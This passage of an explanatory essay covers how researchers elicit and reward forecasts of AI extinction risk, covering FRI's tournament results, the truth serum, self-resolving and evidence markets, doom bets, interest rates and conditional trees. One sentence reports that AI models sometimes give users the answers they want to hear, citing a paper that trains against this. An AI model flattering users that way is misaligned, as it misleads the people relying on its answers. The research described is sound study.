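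The follow-up study on AI was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI ran it in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from among XPT participants who had put AI extinction below 1%, and 11 concerned people whom others had recommended as good advocates for that view. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the initial gap (0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group) can't be used to estimate how far apart superforecasters and experts are in general.

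The study is more informative about how firmly people held their views. Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls with moderators, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policy-makers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the discussion. FRI's summary doesn't describe any reciprocal scoring or accuracy prize for the forecasts about 2100. If there was none, the sceptics' low numbers did not depend on the tournament's rewards.

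One result does suggest that people give weight to the views of their own side. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. FRI thinks this is mostly sensible, because trusted peers who change their views have probably seen important new evidence. It acknowledges that deference to the group could also play a part, and has not yet separated the two explanations.

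Karger noted that the XPT experts' estimates are close to those in earlier expert surveys, where researchers usually just asked people what they thought. Experts' estimates therefore seem fairly stable under different rewards. The same comparison wasn't possible for superforecasters, because nobody had asked them for such estimates before.

He also gave two reasons why recruitment may have made the measured gap too small. Three superforecasters turned down the tournament because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. And the most worried experts may have been too busy working to prevent a disaster to spend months on forecasts. On the other hand, experts who agree to join an unusual four-month tournament may be more open than most to unorthodox ideas, such as the idea that AI could kill everyone.

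The public's answers fell about a million-fold when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages, which is a reason to be cautious about all these comparisons. FRI had also shown people the odds of some very unlikely events. When it later removed the least likely examples, it found that several people were just choosing the lowest number on the list. An incentive would have to be very strong to change answers as much as this rewording did.

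FRI's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts and superforecasters about AI at regular intervals. LEAP (2025) reports one wave, in which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between August and September 2025. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems. Questions like this can show which group understands AI progress better, but they can't show whether payment changes what people say about extinction.

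### Who was right on the questions that have resolved?

In 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected the first accuracy results to be "muddled", with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts on others. He thought the experts might do better on AI. In 2025, FRI scored the 38 resolved questions, and the results matched his expectations.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But the groups made different mistakes. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was faster than almost anyone predicted, but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median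 forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Anyone using this record to judge the extinction forecasts has to decide which questions are relevant. On the four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, these outcomes favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would if the questions were independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models raised the scores on at least three of them. The four outcomes are still stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would be, since survival would favour the superforecasters' extinction forecast over the experts' by only 1.03 to 1.

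But the AI questions are about speed, and the post-tournament survey suggests that speed is the smaller part of the disagreement. Based on their survey answers, superforecasters would raise their median for extinction by 2100 to only 1% if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, while the experts' median would be 6%.

Individual accuracy doesn't favour either side, since it was almost uncorrelated with long-run risk estimates. The participants may have been too similar in skill for 38 questions to reveal a difference, though educated members of the public did score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on those questions. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

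This weakens the argument for trusting people with high reciprocal scores, which depends on good near-term forecasters also being better judges of extinction. FRI could check whether the high scorers were good near-term forecasters by comparing reciprocal scores with accuracy on the 38 questions, but it doesn't report that comparison in its summary of the results.

The benefit of averaging is another reason to be wary of relying on a select few. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, more than five times the difference between the most and least accurate groups. A reader who replaces the median of 29 AI experts with the median of the five best predictors loses some of that benefit and selects for a skill that may be unrelated to forecasting extinction. The low estimates from the top fifths could still be right,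 but those groups' reciprocal scores are not yet much reason to think so.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that nobody can calibrate forecasters on AGI directly, and recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It says that using track records to improve forecasts over much longer periods "remains an open problem".

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction. One of these questions is whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one.

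## Other ways to pay for answers that cannot be checked

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters without waiting for an outcome, but it gives them a reason to repeat what everyone already knows. Researchers have designed several other payment schemes to address this, and a few people have found ways to bet their own money on whether the world will end. Unlike an ordinary prize for accuracy, these schemes can reward a high estimate of extinction risk.

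### Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. The organiser then scores the answers:

score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it)

(A geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale.) An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted.

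Suppose an organiser asks a large group whether they find the case for AI extinction convincing. Those who find it convincing expect 30% of the group to agree, while the rest expect only 8% to find it convincing. The actual share is 20%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction (geometric mean) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 20% | 10.4% | +0.65 |
| Not convinced | 80% | 87.1% | −0.09 |

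A prize for matching other people's answers would give someone convinced of a minority view a reason to hide it, whereas the truth serum pays them for reporting it.

It works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A convinced person expects 30% of the group to be convinced and knows that most people will predict less, so they expect "convinced" to be more common than the group predicts. An unconvinced person expects 92% to be unconvinced and knows that convinced people will predict only 70%, so they expect "unconvinced" to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that in a large enough group, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

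The scheme also pays for good predictions. For each answer, the organiser multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), then adds up the results. The total is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If this part counts as much as the score for the answer, all the payments sum to zero, so whatever one person gains the others lose.

The XPT's organisers collected something close to the data a truth serum needs, since participants gave their own long-run forecasts and predicted other people's. A truth serum would have needed predictions of how many participants' forecasts would fall into each range, such as "below 0.1%" or "above 1%". It would also have paid participants for their own forecasts, which the XPT didn't do. Like reciprocal scoring, it would give nobody a special reason to write zero.

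Publishing the results would weaken the incentive in later surveys. If everyone has read last year's survey and correctly predicts that 20% will be convinced, both answers score zero and honesty adds nothing to the score. Factions can also exploit the scheme. If the convinced people in the example secretly agreed to predict that only 1% would be convinced, their answers would gain more than their predictions lost. With both parts counting equally, each of them would score about 0.90 instead of 0.63.

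Prelec's proof also assumes that people start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. This assumption fits the XPT poorly, since months of sharing evidence changed few minds there. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a related method called peer prediction to train and evaluate language models, describes the assumption of shared starting beliefs as the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs, but the XPT had only about 30 AI experts.

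Even when the truth serum works perfectly, it rewards sincerity, not accuracy. If 20% of people said extinction was impossible and the predictions were the same as in the example, those people would earn the same bonus as the convinced group did.

Researchers have begun applying the idea to AI models, which sometimes give the answers users want to hear. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a Bayesian truth serum as the training reward to reduce this tendency. Language models could also serve as a cheap reference panel for human forecasters. But public training text probably includes the published extinction estimates, so paying forecasters to match the models' answers would pull forecasts toward those estimates.

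### A market that treats its last forecast as the truth

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can be settled without knowing what happened. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as the outcome, because that forecaster had seen the most information.

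Let *m* be the forecast before yours, *q* your own and *r* the last one. Your payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*m*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*)]

Suppose you raise the market's estimate of extinction from 1% to 3%. You gain 0.024 points if the last forecast is 4% and lose 0.009 if it is 1%. In an ordinary market with the same scoring rule, you would lose 0.020 points if humanity survived and collect nothing if it didn't.

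You do best by reporting the number you expect the last forecaster to give. That number matches your honest belief only if you expect the last forecast to equal your belief on average. But your report may influence later forecasters, and two people who agree on an extreme forecast earn more than two who agree on an uncertain one, so you might try to push the others toward false certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that this incentive fades when enough people with independent evidence forecast after you. The last *k* people have too few forecasters after them, so the organiser pays them a flat fee.

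Their formula shows roughly how large *k* must be. Suppose everyone's evidence is right 70% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. The market then needs 71 people after you to guarantee that you expect the last forecast to be within 0.1 percentage points of your own belief. If the evidence is right only 55% of the time, it needs 919. These are worst-case figures, but a margin of 0.1 points is reasonable when the dispute is between 0.38% and 3%. In the 70% case, an organiser who wanted to score 50 forecasters on average would need about 121 participants, slightly more than the roughly 117 superforecasters and AI experts who forecast AI extinction in the XPT.

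The guarantee also requires participants to start with the same beliefs and to have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Without shared beliefs, the result depends on who forecasts last. Suppose 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts take part in random order, and each gives their group's XPT median without learning from anyone else. The expected last forecast is then about 1%, so everyone who understands this should report about 1%, including an expert who believes 10%.

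Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could instead put trusted people at the end. But the dispute over AI extinction is partly about whether to trust superforecasters or experts.

If everyone repeats the previous number, everyone earns zero because nobody has improved on it. This is an advantage over simple matching, which can award the full prize for such agreement. A LessWrong post, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, describes a worse problem with an earlier, simpler version that paid traders according to the market's own price at some point. Manipulators could push the price wherever they liked, because no outcome would reward the traders who corrected it.

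Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave sensibly in markets of this general kind. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory study in which trading was very similar whether or not the market settled on a real outcome. The traders may have taken the question at face value. It is less clear that they would do so if they knew half the other traders held a view they considered absurd. Srinivasan and colleagues thought the most important next step was to run experiments on their own design.

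An organiser could also replace the last forecaster with a calculated average. *WOMAC* (2025) scores each person against the best combination of everyone's forecasts it can find afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's 2023 prediction contest, these scores predicted who would do well on other questions more reliably than outcome-based scores did. But the researchers used the outcomes to tune the combination, so an organiser asking about extinction would have to tune it on other questions and hope that the same people deserved the most weight on both.

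### Settling a market by counting evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) objected that self-resolving markets refer only to their own participants' beliefs. In their alternative, traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the market closes after a set number of items. It then chooses the winning answer at random, with better odds for the answer that more of the evidence supports.

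Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market on which of two language models is better at some task. Each item of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports a model that answers correctly. Traders might try to win by hiding questions that their favourite model gets wrong, but one item among many barely changes the odds. Hossain and colleagues proved that a trader can therefore gain very little by hiding evidence or misreporting a belief. They assume that traders already have their evidence and don't have to work for it.

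It is much harder to apply this to extinction, because the share of evidence on one side is not a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the chance that the market settles on "yes" is

1 / (1 + exp[(share against − share for) / τ])

where the organiser chooses τ. Suppose 3 of 100 items suggest that AI will cause extinction and 97 suggest it won't. With τ = 0.1, the chance of "yes" is 0.008%. With τ = 1, it is 28%. Traders could predict the settlement perfectly and reveal nothing about the risk of extinction except which τ the organiser had picked.

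The market also pays more for evidence when uncertainty is higher. If it measures uncertainty by entropy, the natural measure for its pricing rule, evidence earns about a fifth as much at a price of 3% as at 50%. Somebody also has to check the evidence, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge and letting traders stake money to dispute its rulings. A judge can easily tell whether a model solved a maths problem, but people have argued for years about which facts count as evidence that AI will kill everyone. The collected evidence might still be useful to read, even if the settlement meant little.

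### Paying the believer first

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012 that they be paid in advance. *Betting on bad futures* describes his suggestion. The doubter pays the believer now, and the believer repays a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date.

Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017. Under their terms on Econlib, Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses AI to end the world.

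Doubling $100 in just under 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky or his estate won't pay, the expected return falls to about 4.6%.

These terms imply a probability only if Yudkowsky has no other way to borrow. In that case, if he values a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, he should accept when he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. But the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. With a loan at 3% above inflation, Yudkowsky would owe only about $147 in 2030, and nothing if everyone were dead, so the loan would be better for him than the bet however likely he thinks doom is.

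Yudkowsky also wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he joked that he was using Caplan's talent for winning bets to save the world.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, this one with Greg Colbourn, who is also worried about AI. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn agreed to pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Doubling his money in under four years would give Caplan a return of at least 19% a year, a rate most borrowers would reject. Colbourn may have had other reasons to accept. In 2024 he had made a similar bet for €10,000, with the money going to a group that campaigns to pause AI development. He said that much of that bet's value to him was in showing that he was serious.

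Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is almost certain of extinction by 2030, but a weak one to someone who puts the risk at 25% by 2100, or about 0.4% a year. That risk would persuade someone to borrow only if the interest rate were no more than about 0.4 percentage points above what they would otherwise accept.

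A tournament could also use advance payment, which in theory would restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose an organiser wants to pay each forecaster $1,000 minus a Brier penalty, scaled so that the worst score earns nothing. The organiser immediately pays each forecaster what their forecast would earn if humanity went extinct. If humanity survives, the organiser pays the difference between that amount and what the forecast earns for a "no".

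| Forecast | Paid now | Paid later if humanity survives | Expected total for someone who believes 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $970.00 |
| 0.38% | $7.59 | $992.40 | $970.22 |
| 3% | $59.10 | $940 | $970.90 |
| 10% | $190 | $800 | $966.00 |

Forecasters now earn the most by reporting honestly. Anyone who forecasts below 50% receives money on both dates, so the organiser doesn't have to collect repayment from them. The incentive is still tiny, at 90 cents for reporting 3% instead of zero.

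Delay causes more trouble here than under an ordinary prize, because it reduces the value of only the second payment. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and values the later payment at a fraction *d* of its face value, their best report is 1 − *d*(1 − *p*). Someone who believes the probability is 3%, and wants 5% a year for waiting, does best to report about 16% on a question that resolves in three years and close to 100% on a question about 2100. The organiser could cancel this effect by adding interest to the later payment, but the rate would have to match the one each forecaster privately requires. If the organiser pays 4% a year to someone who wants 5%, that person's best report on the three-year question is 5.7%, almost twice their real belief.

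### What interest rates say about the end of the world

If a private loan can serve as a bet on extinction, the bond market might also contain a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who expect advanced AI soon should save less. They will need their savings less if AI makes them rich, and they won't be able to spend them if it kills them. Interest rates would then have to rise to attract savers. Since inflation-adjusted rates over 30 to 50 years are low, they concluded that either advanced AI is a long way off or markets are badly underestimating it.

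In a standard economic model,

real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + *γ* × growth rate

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, adds about 7 percentage points to the rate. If *γ* is 1, expecting growth of 15% a year instead of 2% adds 13 points.

Interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect extinction or explosive growth very soon. But they can't distinguish between the XPT's medians, because a 3% risk by 2100 adds about 0.04 percentage points to the rate, a 0.38% risk adds about 0.005, and ordinary economic news moves rates by more than either in a day. A high rate also wouldn't show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or kill them.

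A rise in interest rates might not reveal even that much. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy where AI takes over people's work and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI. If each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households compete for wealth beforehand. In the model, this competition raises interest rates substantially, even if nobody fears extinction.

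Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only makes existing goods cheaper, people will get less from each extra dollar and have less reason to save. But if it leads to something new and valuable, such as a treatment for ageing, they may save more to afford it. Interest rates could then stay low even though investors expect rapid progress.

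Bond markets also share a weakness with prediction markets on extinction. Someone who is sure that investors underestimate the risk can borrow and spend, but will profit only if other investors become worried before extinction happens. Perhaps for this reason, low interest rates are better evidence of what investors believe than of whether they are right.

### Betting on things that might come first

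Organisers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking about an earlier event that people would survive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't.

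At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is 20%. If they win, they should be alive to collect, but the money might be worth less to them in a world that had suddenly become much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much there, they would need a 33% chance to break even.

Someone still has to connect explosive growth to extinction. In 2022, Karger and colleagues suggested doing this with *conditional trees*, which break a distant outcome into a sequence of earlier events. In one of their examples, the first event is AI scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, the second is world economic growth exceeding 15% a year by 2045, and the last is AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2070.

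To choose good questions before any of them resolves, they proposed an *Evidence Ratio*. Let *A* be the early event and *X* the distant one:

Evidence Ratio = |mean *P*(*X* if *A*) − mean *P*(*X* if not *A*)| / (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

The means and standard deviations come from a panel of superforecasters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the chance of explosive growth is 45% if AI passes the programming test and 10% if it doesn't. If the panel's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points in each case, the ratio is about 3.5. Karger and colleagues contrast this with a tree that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. The chance of explosive growth is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

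Teams that write questions would compete for high ratios, and the organiser could pay them as soon as the panel had answered. However, the ratio rises when panel members agree, even if only because they share a mistaken theory. It also doesn't account for how likely the early event is. Karger and colleagues note that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of extinction, but it is so unlikely that nobody would probably learn anything from asking about it. A naval skirmish is much more likely but would barely change anyone's mind.

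FRI later used a measure called *value of information* that takes the event's likelihood into account. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 0.38% chance and a serious AI accident by 2030 a 10% chance. They would raise their extinction forecast to 2% if the accident happened and lower it to 0.2% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%. On average, learning whether the accident happened would move this forecaster's estimate by about 0.32 percentage points.

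This arithmetic can reveal some misreporting without waiting for an outcome. For example, a forecaster might give an overall risk of 0.38% but also see a 10% chance of an accident that would raise their estimate to 10%. Those answers are inconsistent, because the chance of the accident alone contributes 1% to the overall risk. The check can't detect misreporting by someone who shades all their answers consistently.

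In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the approach for FRI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each result would change their view of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

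Even the best questions gave the superforecasters little information. On a scale where 100% is the most information a question could provide, the top question scored 6.34%. It was about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The best question due by 2030 scored 3.55%, and was about whether AI systems would do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The best question from the forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Only eight people made these judgments, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

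A question can also be informative to everyone without helping to settle who is right. In a post written with FRI, Avital Morris explains that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the XPT's short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risks those questions were meant to foreshadow. If both groups give an event a 40% chance and it happens, the result favours neither. Both might become more worried, but they could still disagree just as much. Had the experts said 60% and the superforecasters 20%, the same event would have favoured the experts by three to one. The four resolved AI questions did separate the groups to some extent, but the XPT's organisers had not selected all their questions for this purpose.

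Better questions are hard to find, partly because the two sides are looking for different evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group cared most about whether researchers learn to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harm. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often start from different concepts. Asking everyone the same conditional questions may then miss the source of the disagreement. The post suggests using another person's model with one's own probabilities.

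Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put FRI's four most informative indicators online, along with the question of whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100. For each indicator, forecasters also answer a pair of questions about how likely that outcome is if the indicator event happens and if it doesn't. Metaculus can score the indicator forecasts within forecasters' lifetimes, while they can still care about the results. When an indicator resolves, the site can discard the question in the pair that no longer applies, but the other is still about extinction by 2100.
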